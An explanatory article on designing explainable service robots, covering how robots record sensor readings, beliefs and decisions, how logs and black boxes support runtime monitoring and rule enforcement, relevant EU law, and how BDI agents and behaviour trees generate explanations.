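# Explainable service robots: building explanation into the architecture for monitoring, adaptation and rule enforcement

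## Service robots, explanations and runtime control

An explainable service robot works among people and can explain its behaviour to them. The subject spans robotics and software engineering. A robot's behaviour results from many programs running at once, and ordinarily none of them records why the robot as a whole acted as it did. An engineer who wants such a record has to design for it from the start. Other software can then also use the record to monitor the robot, adapt it or enforce rules on it.

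ISO 8373:2021, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines a service robot as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The 2012 edition also excluded industrial automation, but the 2021 edition dropped that clause, according to *Definition Service Robots 2026* from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Research on explanation mostly concerns robots in the older, narrower sense, such as machines that escort patients or fetch objects outside industrial settings. To count as a robot, a machine also needs some autonomy. A vehicle that can only follow markers on the floor does not qualify because it cannot determine its own path, so it makes no route choices to explain.

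The prevalence of service robots is usually measured by sales rather than by the number in use. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). This figure covers a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry, so the true total is presumably higher (full release in Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). "Professional" here means that the robot needs a trained operator, but the patients and visitors who meet one in a hospital corridor have had no training.

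### The software inside

In a robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to the wards, the lowest layer of software consists of drivers, which read the laser scanner, cameras and wheel sensors and send current to the motors. Perception software uses the sensor readings to identify things such as a wall, an open door or a person walking. A world model stores a map of the building, the robot's estimated position on it and the things most recently identified there. It also stores facts that the sensors can't detect, such as which ward ordered which drug.

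The task planner sits above these. It takes an order ("this box to ward 4 by ten o'clock") and works out the steps: leave the pharmacy, take the lift, drive to the nurses' station, announce the delivery, wait until somebody takes the box. Each step uses a skill, such as navigation or speech. Within navigation, one part plans a route across the map, and another sets the speed and direction many times a second and can brake for obstacles that are not on the map. So the robot may stop because the task planner has cancelled the delivery, or because a low-level controller has braked while the task planner continues with the delivery.

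Many robots connect these parts with ROS, the Robot Operating System, a framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Each program is a node, and nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. The laser driver publishes its scans on one topic, and any node that uses them subscribes to it. A node can also send another node a request and wait for the reply. For a long job, such as driving to ward 4, it can hand the job to another node and receive progress reports until the job ends.

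A node can publish on a topic without identifying the nodes that subscribe to it, so engineers can replace the camera software without changing the planner. This separation also makes the robot's movements harder to explain, because the reasons for a movement are spread across several nodes and the messages between them do not have to include them. The standard ROS velocity message, for example, contains three numbers for straight-line speed and three for rotation, but no field for a reason.

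### A stop in the corridor

A robot delivering medicine stops halfway to ward 4. Its laser scanner may have detected an obstacle, such as a bed left against the wall. A patient may be approaching, and the robot is following a rule to give way to patients. Or a fault in the navigation software may have made it lose the robot's position on the map and stop the wheels. In all three cases the velocity message contains six zeros, and a nurse at the end of the corridor sees only that the robot has stopped.

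The nurse will probably settle on some explanation anyway. People attribute beliefs and intentions to robots much as they do to each other, and when a robot doesn't explain itself, they make up an explanation that may not match what the software did. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a main reason for building robots that explain themselves. Many of the 62 papers it reviews were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios.

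A wrong guess has practical consequences. If the nurse mistakes a fault for an obstacle, she looks for something to move and the medicine is not delivered. If the patient thinks the robot has broken down when it is politely waiting for him, he may wait for help. Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) note in *What you need to know about a learning robot* that lay users find robot behaviour hardest to understand when something has gone wrong, which is also when they most need to understand it correctly.

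### What counts as an explanation

Several engineering definitions of explanation build on Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. A non-functional requirement is a quality that a system should have, like reliability, as opposed to a task that it should perform. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, took the definition over for hospital robots. It has four parts:

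- X, the explanandum, is the thing to explain. Here it is the stop in the corridor.
- G is the group of stakeholders for whom the explanation is meant, for instance the nurses on ward 4.
- C is the context, for instance a busy corridor with a patient in it.
- M is the means, whatever produces the explanation.

An explanation is something that makes any representative of group G understand X in context C, and a system is explainable if some means M can produce one. A "representative" is a typical member with the knowledge and abilities expected of the group. A robot's warning symbol can therefore still count as an explanation for nurses even if one nurse has never seen it before.

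The definition makes explainability relative to X, G and C, so calling a robot explainable conveys very little until all three are specified. Bersani and colleagues therefore write each requirement as a triple ⟨X, G, C⟩ and pair it with the means that will satisfy it. They also grade systems on six levels, from no explainability to explanations that several cooperating agents produce together. The choice of G matters a lot. Beierling and colleagues asked experts on a robot learning algorithm to explain it for lay people, and nine gave complete answers. Nearly all of these answers contained concepts that the lay readers did not understand, even though the experts knew who their audience was.

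M can be separate from the robot. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), which gives an early version of the same definition, allows M to be a manual or a human expert. If a technician can go through the robot's records overnight and tell the ward in the morning what happened, the technician makes the robot explainable. The robot is self-explainable only when M is built into it, which is what a nurse waiting for medicine needs.

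C is the weak point, because it has been used for two different things. Köhl and colleagues use it for the context in which a person takes in the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl had already suggested why this matters, since someone short of time may fail to understand a complicated matter that they would understand at leisure. Bersani and colleagues use C for factors that may affect X, such as the patient's health, people's walking speed and the battery charge. They add that the stakeholder must be able to interpret these factors, so they leave controller settings out of an explanation for a doctor but include them in one for a system administrator. But whether a nurse has ten seconds to spare is plainly a separate matter from where the patient is in the corridor. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, therefore define one context for the explanation and another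 for the thing explained. This also lets them specify exactly whether an explanation comes before, during or after the event.

In the same paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition in a more debatable way, requiring an explanation to consist of "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. This is reasonable because a false explanation that satisfies everybody is worse than useless. But proof is a demanding standard for a robot in a corridor that has only a laser scanner's estimate of where the patient is. They concede that complete correctness is a problem for models of the surroundings, and they support the stricter wording only with two invented traffic scenarios.

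A more workable demand is that explanations be faithful, meaning that they name the causes that actually produced the behaviour. Bohlender and Köhl contrast faithful explanations with made-up stories, and they warn that a person's feeling of having understood does not show which one they received. If the robot announces "I am letting you pass" after a navigation fault, the patient may be content even though the explanation is false.

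Explaining also differs from logging. Bohlender and Köhl describe a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. An engineer can find the message in the log and see why the route changed. The average driver cannot, so the log is not an explanation for drivers, whereas an accident symbol on the map might be. The medicine robot's log could likewise hold every message from the minute before the stop and still not be an explanation for a nurse. For some groups, the log needs a good deal of processing by an explainer, the component that turns a question and recorded data into an answer.

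Justifying a behaviour also differs from explaining it, and the literature is careless about the distinction. Anjomshoae and colleagues, for example, describe generating an explanation as "justifying" why the robot took an action. An explanation gives the causes of a behaviour, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it right. Suppose the navigation fault stops the robot just as a patient comes round the corner. The stop is justified because the rule about patients requires it, but the fault caused it. An inspector who hears only the justification will conclude that the rule works, when in fact the robot will not stop for a patient if its navigation software is working.

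### Monitoring, adaptation and enforcement

Runtime monitoring means observing a running system and reporting whether it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For example, a hospital might specify that the robot stands still whenever a patient is within two metres. The monitor tracks the robot's speed and the patient's distance, and raises an alarm if the robot moves while a patient is that close, but it does not control the robot.

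The wording of the specification determines what a monitor can report. Under the specification "the robot eventually delivers the medicine", a monitor can never report that a stuck robot has failed, because the delivery could still happen later. Adding a deadline lets the monitor report a failure once the time runs out. Bersani and colleagues set such a time limit for their hospital mission and count the robot as dependable if it completes the mission within it.

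Runtime enforcement changes the system's behaviour so that it meets the specification. The component that does this, the enforcer, might sit between the navigation skill and the motors and replace a forward command with a zero whenever a patient is too near. It needs an interface for reading the robot's state, called a probe, and one for acting on it, called an effector. If the probe provides no information about patients, the enforcer cannot apply a rule about them. Real rules also tend to have exceptions (give way, unless the medicine is urgent). SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, have a form that allows for exceptions.

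Adaptation is broader and covers any case where software changes its own plan, settings or structure when conditions change. The change need not come from a rule. For example, a robot that meets a crowd in the same corridor every noon could switch to the service lift, and one with a dirty laser scanner could slow down and rely more on its cameras.

A common design for adaptation is the MAPE-K loop, which IBM researchers proposed in the early 2000s for computer systems that manage themselves. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. Suppose the medicine robot has stood still for forty seconds. The monitoring step only collects data, in this case the robot's position, its speed, the latest scans and the time. The analysis step determines whether anything is wrong. It compares the data with the shared knowledge, which includes the map, the delivery deadline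 and the usual length of a stop, and concludes that the medicine will be late. The planning step picks a response, perhaps another corridor or a call to a technician, and the execution step turns it into commands for the robot's skills. The loop then repeats, and new data show whether the robot has moved.

The analysis is difficult because a robot may stand still for forty seconds for different reasons, which call for different responses. If a bed is blocking the corridor, a detour makes sense. If the robot is giving way to a patient, it should wait, because a detour might take it across the patient's path. If the navigation software has lost track of the robot's position, any new route will start from the wrong place on the map. A loop that measures only the delay cannot tell these causes apart.

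## What the robot must record

The robot has to record the processing steps between its sensors and its motors as they happen, because many of them stay in a program's memory for only a fraction of a second. Without that record, people can't tell afterwards whether a bed, a patient or a software fault caused the robot's behaviour.

### From laser scan to stopped wheels

For each decision, the robot must record six things: the sensor reading, the belief that the perception software draws from it (such as "a patient is approaching"), the options that the planner considers, the plan it chooses, the command it sends and the result that the wheel sensors measure. ROS makes readings and commands easy to save because nodes already publish them on topics. The options and the chosen plan are harder to save because they tend to stay inside the planner, which discards them on its next cycle unless a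 programmer adds code to write them out.

*Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, by Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, makes that code a standard part of every decision. Its pattern is called TriQPAN (trigger, query, process, action and notify). In the last step, the program sends a message about the decision. The message format in Explainable Agent Patterns' *XAgProcess Event Overview* has fields for the triggering event, the criteria, the queries and the actions.

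Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply the idea to the whole robot. They send all information to one central component, which makes the high-level decisions and stores the readings, the beliefs and the reason for each plan. Other components may exchange messages directly, to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the central one receives a copy. So far this is only a design, illustrated with a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste.

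Each record needs a timestamp, but timestamps alone do not establish causes. A robot may contain several computers whose clocks disagree by a few milliseconds, so a brake command can appear to precede the belief that led to it. *IoXT* (2026), a proposal for networks of connected sensors and devices, therefore includes the clock's uncertainty in each record (2 milliseconds in its example). Each record also lists the earlier records it derives from (its parents), and all records in a chain share a trace identifier.

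Here is such a log for the stop in the corridor, with invented values. In the last column, the robot loses track of its position just as a patient comes round the corner.

| Entry | Time | Bed in the way | Patient approaching | Fault, with a patient nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laser scan | 10:42:07.10 | Object 1.4 m ahead | Object 1.4 m ahead | Object 1.4 m ahead |
| 2. Belief about the object, from 1 | 10:42:07.18 | Fixed obstacle | Patient approaching | Patient approaching |
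| 3. Belief about own position, from 1 | 10:42:07.19 | Known | Known | Lost |
| 4. Options | 10:42:07.22 | Wait or detour | Wait or detour | Stop only |
| 5. Decision | 10:42:07.24 | Stop, because of 2 | Stop, because of 2 | Stop, because of 3 |
| 6. Velocity command, from 5 | 10:42:07.25 | Six zeros | Six zeros | Six zeros |
| 7. Result, from 6 | 10:42:07.60 | Standing still | Standing still | Standing still |

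Entries 1, 6 and 7, which a plain recording is most likely to contain, are identical in all three cases. Entry 2 distinguishes the bed from the patient but not the patient from the fault, because the robot has detected a patient in both of those cases. Entry 3 suggests a fault, but a robot can lose its position and still stop because of the patient. Only the reference in entry 5 shows which case occurred.

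To find out why the robot stopped, an explainer starts at the command and follows the references back to the decision and then to the belief behind it. *IoXT* lists the operations this requires, such as looking up records by device, trace or time. It also includes an operation that freezes the records from around an incident so that they are not lost.

### Recordings, event logs and black boxes

On robots that run ROS, nodes can already write text messages to a shared log, and a tool called rosbag saves the messages from chosen topics to a file. *What is Robotics Observability Scaling ROS from Prototype to Production*, a talk at the ROS developers' conference ROSCon, advises putting text logs, start-up settings and video into the same recording, so that one file contains everything needed to reproduce the robot's internal state.

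A robot's logs are difficult to search. Han and Norton (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, object that rosbag files are hard to query and that ordinary software logs do not link related data. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, point out that raw robot logs also contain many similar messages unrelated to the incident being investigated.

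Recordings can still help people directly. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022) describes a system that displays a robot's recorded laser points and path in the place where it drove. Someone who wonders why the robot took a detour can see an obstacle that is no longer there. But the viewer has to infer that the obstacle caused the detour, and the same kind of inference would be wrong in the last column of the corridor log.

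Event sourcing organises the record around changes of state. Most programs save only their latest state. An event-sourced program saves the sequence of changes, and it can restore an earlier state by applying them in order, as *In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (2025) explains. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, does this for a robot's world model. At revision *r* the model is a snapshot *S*ᵣ, which contains objects, the relations between them and the observations that support them. An update *u* adds, replaces or removes one object or relation, and a fixed function *F* produces the next snapshot:

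*S*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ᵣ, *u*)

The software rejects update *u* unless it lists the current revision, *r*, as its starting revision. A slow perception node therefore can't overwrite newer information with a change computed from an old snapshot. If the planner records which revision it used, an engineer can later rebuild that revision and see the patient's position in the model when the robot decided to wait.

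Li replayed 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, 78,369 frames in all, and recovered the exact final state every time. The software also detected all 412 corruptions that Li inserted into the logs. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Each record's hash also covers the previous record's hash, so a change to one record breaks the chain. These results show that the bookkeeping works on simulated runs, but Li did not test it on a moving robot. The four kinds of update also cover only objects and relations, so the planner's options and choice would need a separate format.

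*RegenHarness* (2026), which describes a framework for robot agents, distinguishes rebuilding a past state from repeating the run, because a model with a random element may respond differently the second time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), on software agents, counts changes to the rules as events too. A hospital would need to do the same, because if somebody changes the give-way rule at noon, an explanation of a stop at eleven has to use the old rule.

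Winfield and Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, and another describes what the box contains. Further numbered records hold the operating data, with fields for motor demands and actual positions, sensor values, camera frames, sound clips, commands and replies. Once the box is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that the box cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues also envisage robots using the box to answer "Why did you just do that?", but concede in a footnote that a robot reading its own box breaks the one-way rule.

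The draft includes a decision field with a four-digit code and an optional reason. In the sample record, the code is 0020 and the reason is "obstacle detected", which resembles entry 5 in the corridor log. But the whole field is optional, as are the sensor and motor fields. Apart from a standard header, the draft requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum in each of these records. A manufacturer could therefore comply without giving an accident investigator any reasons for the robot's decisions.

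The draft's suggested timing is also coarse, with one motor and sensor record every two seconds as a possible default. The corridor sequence takes 0.15 seconds from scan to command, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres between records. These records may be enough to reconstruct a collision roughly, but the robot must log software events as they occur to show their order.

The draft's checksum reveals accidental damage but offers little protection against forgery. To address this, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built a black box for ROS robots that periodically places proofs of the recorded data on a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. Storing the proofs outside the log also closes a gap in Li's design, where an attacker who can replace the whole log can compute a new, consistent chain of hashes. These methods don't make an entry accurate, so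 if the perception software mistakes a coat stand for a patient, the blockchain permanently preserves the error.

### Recording causes on purpose

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the sentences that people will need, whereas all the designs above start from the data that a robot happens to produce. The method relies on provenance, a record of the people, data and activities that led to a result. An expert first writes sample explanations. An engineer then marks the words that vary from case to case, finds where the application stores the corresponding values and designs templates that link those values to the decision.

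The application only has to log the values while it runs. When somebody asks for an explanation, the explanation software fills in the templates, and a query traces the links from the decision back to whatever influenced it. For the medicine robot, a sample sentence might be "I stopped because [a patient] was coming towards me". From that sentence, the engineer can work out that the robot must save the type of object it detected and the link between the detection and the stop. Writing the sample sentence first seems right, because the engineer can then find missing log entries before the robot reaches the ward.

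Huynh and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit-card and school-place decisions. The school case needed 12 sentences, each taking roughly two hours of engineering. The engineers were among the method's inventors. They estimated the time from the dates of their software changes and did not count the work of connecting the service to a real application. On a robot, that work could easily be the larger job because the values are spread over many nodes.

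*Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* (Galeas, Tudela and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working robot in a small test apartment recorded causes. The robot's programs communicate through a shared graph, called the runtime knowledge model, which contains what the robot currently treats as true about itself, its task and the people nearby. For example, when the person-detection program recognises a therapist, it changes the graph, and other programs react.

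The graph also feeds an episodic memory, a store of past events with two levels. The lower level keeps every change to the graph. For the upper level, a separate program picks out significant events and writes each one into a table with its time and cause. Most of these events are conditions for starting or abandoning a task, and the developers specify them in advance.

In one use case, the robot carries medicine on its tray and follows a therapist. The published log records the therapist's command as the cause of this task. The robot abandons the task 119 seconds later, with "Robot.lost(therapist)" recorded as the cause, and then starts an alarm task, with the abandonment recorded as its cause. The last two entries have the same timestamp because the log counts in whole seconds, but the cause column still shows their order.

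When someone asks a question, the software looks for the latest matching event, collects its causes and replaces each with a stored description. A language model then rewrites the result for the listener.

### How the record limits the explanation

Galeas and colleagues' second use case shows a weakness in those stored descriptions. The robot stops following because its battery is low and three people are close to its path. When asked why the path was unsafe, the software first retrieves the cause, which is that three persons were in view. It then retrieves the effect, which is that the path was unsafe because there were "more than four persons". The second number apparently comes from a description written beforehand. The language model's answer hides the contradiction, and the robot announces that three people exceeded the safety threshold.

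Thirty people rated this answer and two others, and the marks were generally high. The questionnaire covered clarity, completeness, terminology and language, so the marks don't show that the answers were true. The real threshold might be three or five, and nobody can tell from the robot's answer.

The limit is logical, so more careful descriptions would not remove it. *HEXAR* (2026), an architecture with several explainers, represents each explainer as a function of the question and the available context. If the bed, the patient and the fault leave identical records, the explainer receives the same input each time and has no basis for giving different answers. If it names one cause for all three stops, it will be wrong about two of them, so it can truthfully only list the possibilities. A better language model does not help and may make the wrong answer more convincing.

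Galeas and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't explain tasks nobody foresaw, because the developers choose the significant events beforehand. Luckcuck and colleagues add that behaviour is hard to explain when it comes from a part that works entirely separately from the recording component. An emergency brake wired directly to a bumper would be an example.

A robot that keeps a detailed log still needs a way to turn it into explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) assesses a service robot that can serve coffee and whose planner logs what it did and why. The log can support answers to a broad range of questions, and these answers are reliable because the information comes straight from the planner. But the developers have to extract each answer by hand, so the log is no use to someone who wants an explanation while the robot is serving them.

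### Storage, bandwidth and privacy

Raw sensor data takes up most of the space. Han and Norton cite the robot HERB, which typically generated 0.1 GB a minute, or 144 GB over a full day, and 0.5 GB a minute at peak times. According to the ROSCon talk, full-resolution data can exceed 1 TB an hour, and uploading that live would take a steady connection of over two gigabits per second. The talk therefore distinguishes full-resolution data from reduced versions, such as one front-camera image a second, which are enough for a first look at an incident.

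Entries about beliefs and decisions are tiny by comparison. Li's records average about 634 bytes, so ten a second would total about 23 MB an hour. Li's prototype is still slow, because it rechecks the entire log before adding each record. Writing 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds, and Li accepts that this is unsuitable for fast data.

Han and Norton recommend storing data selectively and linking each summary to the raw data behind it, so that a person can ask for more detail. They also propose deleting a summary and its raw data together. Logging uses computing power and network capacity that the robot needs for its own work, though Fernández-Becerra and colleagues report that their black box had minimal effects on performance, even at high data rates.

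Recording can also compromise the privacy of patients and staff. The black box draft has fields for camera frames and microphone clips, and a picture from a hospital corridor can reveal who is ill. Even the compact log of Galeas and colleagues records people's roles and when the robot detected them, so over a few weeks it could become a partial record of staff movements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits organisations to the personal data their purpose requires and restricts how long they may keep it.

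Saving only the belief "patient approaching" protects the patient's privacy better than saving the image, but an inspector who suspects that the robot mistakes laundry trolleys for patients needs the image to check. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite images within minutes and keep only those from around a collision, an unexplained stop or a complaint. Entries on a public blockchain are meant to be permanent, but the hospital can still delete the images if it puts only proofs there.

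### What the law and standards require

Two EU laws have logging rules relevant to these records, but neither set of rules requires a log that a patient could understand. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III requires control systems to support a log of interventions and of the safety software versions installed after sale, for five years after each upload.

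The same annex sets a further duty for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and retain the data for one year, solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This duty may well not apply to a medicine robot whose stopping rule is fixed code, but it might apply if the robot uses a learned patient detector that performs a safety function.

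Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. Other articles generally require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not list particular entries for most systems, so whether a log should include beliefs, options or reasons is a matter of interpretation.

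The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as inferring people's emotions from their faces, and the later date applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Whether a robot counts as high-risk depends on what its AI does and which product laws cover it.

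IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to requiring explanations. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups that include users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. The grades for investigators largely concern what the system records, while the middle grades for users include a brief explanation of the latest behaviour on request. The standard does not set the grade a product must reach, and a robot can score well for investigators without explaining anything to nurses, so a hospital that wants explanations for its nurses has to specify the users' grade in the contract.

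## Explaining actions from goals, beliefs and plans

A log is easiest to turn into an explanation when the decision-making program already works with statements people can understand. BDI agents choose a plan by checking beliefs stored in this form, so an explanation can directly include the beliefs that determined the choice.

### How a BDI agent chooses a plan

BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Beliefs are statements like those in the corridor log, such as "a patient is approaching". A desire is something the agent should bring about, such as getting the medicine to ward 4, and an intention is a plan it has committed to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) defines a plan as π = (τ, γ, β), where τ is the event that triggers the plan, γ is the condition under which it applies, and β is a sequence of steps, each either an action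 or a smaller plan.

In each cycle, the agent first updates its beliefs from the latest sensor data. Every change in its beliefs or goals counts as an event. The agent then searches its plan library for plans whose trigger matches an event and rejects those whose condition doesn't follow from its current beliefs. It commits to one of the remaining plans and carries out a step.

Suppose the medicine robot has two plans for the event "a patient is approaching". If the medicine is not urgent, the robot gives way by stopping, waiting until the patient has passed and then driving on. If the medicine is urgent, the robot slows down, announces itself and keeps to the wall. On a routine delivery, only the first plan applies, so the robot stops.

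When a nurse asks why the robot stopped, the explainer looks up the stop in the log and finds the plan it was a step of. From the plan it gets the triggering event (the new belief about the patient) and the belief that met the plan's condition (the medicine is not urgent). Then it finds the goal the plan serves, which is letting patients pass. If a low-level controller braked on its own, the stop belongs to no plan, and the explainer has to report that it found none.

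*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method as running an algorithm over a log of the agent's past mental states and actions, and selecting which beliefs and goals to mention. The selection takes some care because a robot holds many beliefs at any moment, most of them irrelevant to the question.

### Choosing which reasons to give

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an exact selection procedure that works on a goal-plan tree, in which goals branch into smaller goals and finally into actions. Some goals require all their branches, while others are choice points that need only one.

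The worked example is an agent that fetches coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. To explain why it picked up its own card, the procedure collects:

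- the goals above the action, in this case getting kitchen coffee. It leaves out the choice point "get coffee", which is less informative.
- the beliefs that made the action possible, namely that the agent had its own card and that a staff card was available.
- the beliefs that ruled out other options, namely that Ann was not in her office.
- the preferences among options that were available, which Winikoff calls valuings. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

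The procedure also drops any condition that an earlier step of the plan brought about. For instance, being at the shop would not explain buying coffee there, because the agent would have gone to the shop to buy it.

The reported preferences may be false, because the procedure infers them from available options that the agent did not take. The agent may have used the first applicable plan in its library without comparing it with others. Winikoff has a separate type of choice point for options that the agent tries in a fixed order, and the procedure reports no preferences there. If an engineer uses the wrong type for these options, the robot will explain its action by a preference it never had.

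Six reasons are a lot to give for picking up a card, and a contrastive question, which asks why the agent did one thing instead of another, reduces the number. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the only two reasons left are that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The procedure removes the goals and conditions that both actions share. It also removes the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those if they had been surprising.

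Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation exceeded about ten reasons. This is encouraging for robots with large plan libraries, whose full explanations could contain dozens of reasons.

People usually leave the alternative unstated. Only 28% of the why-questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of users' questions to robots, contain an explicit contrast. When a question has none, Winikoff's software considers every valid alternative and keeps any reason that would appear in at least one of the answers. This is safer than guessing a single alternative. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation contrasts this with tossing it. That contrast filtered out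 the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone would need to know if they were wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment.

Wang and colleagues' software selects reasons without needing an alternative. In their example, a user asks a kitchen robot to move cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot opens the dishwasher first. The software gathers the conditions of the active plan and the plans above it, along with the later actions that will change those conditions. The relevant condition here is that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding cups. People in their survey rated this kind of answer as more useful than a long list of the robot's beliefs.

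### The central executive and the dry run

In Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture, a central executive receives all of the robot's information. It consists of a BDI agent, which makes the decisions, and an explainer. They restrict machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images.

Two invented conversations with their inspection rover show how this would work. The rover takes radiation readings at fixed waypoints in a nuclear waste store and keeps a set distance from the steel drums. As it drives from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors indicate an obstacle, so the agent forms the belief that there is one, gives up on B and drives to C. When the operator asks "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?", the explainer follows the stored chain backwards and answers that there is an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles.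 It could add a camera image so the operator could check whether the obstacle is real.

This answer deals with B but gives no reason for choosing C over another waypoint, D. To give one, the explainer would need the options the agent considered.

In the other conversation, a nuclear inspector wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule, and asks why it can't go to waypoint X. The log doesn't contain the answer because the rover has never tried to go there. The explainer therefore does a dry run by passing the instruction "go to waypoint X" to the agent, which looks for a suitable plan and checks whether it can carry it out. When the check fails, the agent returns the reason, and the explainer can then tell the inspector that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

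This would require programmers to modify the agent's reasoning cycle so that the explainer can trigger it, find the plan that matches the request and identify what blocks it. They would presumably also have to stop the rover from setting off if nothing blocks the plan. Otherwise, if a rule were missing, an inspector's test for it would send the rover into the drums. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest running such tests in a simulated environment before connecting the agent to the robot, which avoids this problem.

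A dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs, so a rover that refuses to approach X might accept the same instruction after a map update. Formal verification covers more cases. Luckcuck and colleagues point to a program that exhaustively checks whether agents written in a language called Gwendolen can ever make a decision that violates a given property. Neither method ensures that the map is correct.

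Luckcuck and colleagues call their work a vision paper and leave the implementation for later. The paper is dated October 2022 and was posted as a preprint in June 2026.

### A social robot that traces its decisions

Stange and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, built a robot that bases its explanations on its own decisions. They used Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, and gave it five needs: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. The robot also tracks two needs of the user, contact and rest. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that rises over time and can jump after an event, as the robot's need for social contact does when a person appears.

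The robot satisfies its needs through strategies, such as initiating contact or charging its battery. Its decision engine builds possible sequences of strategies and estimates the level of every need at the end of each sequence. In slightly simplified notation, it scores a sequence *P* as

*f*(*P*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *n*ₖ(*P*)²

where *n*ₖ(*P*) is the expected level of need *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. The lowest score wins, and the robot starts the first strategy in that sequence. Squaring makes one pressing need count for more than several mild ones. With equal weights, a single need at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the score, while three needs at 0.3 add only 0.27 between them.

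At each decision, the engine saves a snapshot of the chosen strategy and the current needs, which the explainer uses to fill in sentence templates. If a user asks what the robot is doing, the explainer names the action ("I am greeting you"). If the user asks why, it names the intention ("I wanted to establish contact with you"). If the user asks for more detail, it adds the need behind the intention and whether the level of that need was high, medium or "existent".

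The last of these answers may not be faithful, because the explainer names the need that the strategy affects most, which isn't necessarily the need that decided the choice. The templates have no slot for two other possible reasons. The engine scores whole sequences, so it can choose a strategy because it allows a better one afterwards. It also excludes recently used strategies for 30 seconds to avoid repetition, so the robot may be carrying out its second choice.

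Twelve people met the robot in a laboratory furnished as a living room. A system failure cut one session short, and the other 11 lasted about seven minutes on average. The experimenters told participants to find out what the robot was doing and why, and said they could ask it. The robot chose its own behaviour, but the experimenters signalled the person's arrival and a drop in energy by hand.

The robot recognised 16 of 29 requests for an explanation. In nine of those 16 cases, it replied that it was doing nothing or pursuing no goal, so only seven requests received an informative answer. Many of the nine cases involved the robot driving away from the person. The dialogue software had sent that command directly, bypassing the decision engine, so the explainer had no information about it.

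Stange and colleagues count those nine replies as correct but not very helpful. That seems generous, because the person had just watched the robot leave. Participants rated the explanations 5.27 out of 7 for being understandable, but only 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for helping them understand why the robot behaved as it did. The sample was only eleven people, but the failure with the driving command doesn't depend on sample size. Stange and colleagues plan to link all behaviours to the events that caused them and to let the robot explain its last action when it is idle.

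### Searching a behaviour tree for causes

Each of Pepper's strategies is a behaviour tree, a common way of programming robots with or without a BDI agent. The software regularly sends a signal called a tick to the top of the tree, and the tick passes down through the branches from left to right. Each node that receives it returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order for as long as they succeed. A fallback node runs its children in order until one succeeds or is still running. The nodes at the ends of the branches check conditions or carry out actions.

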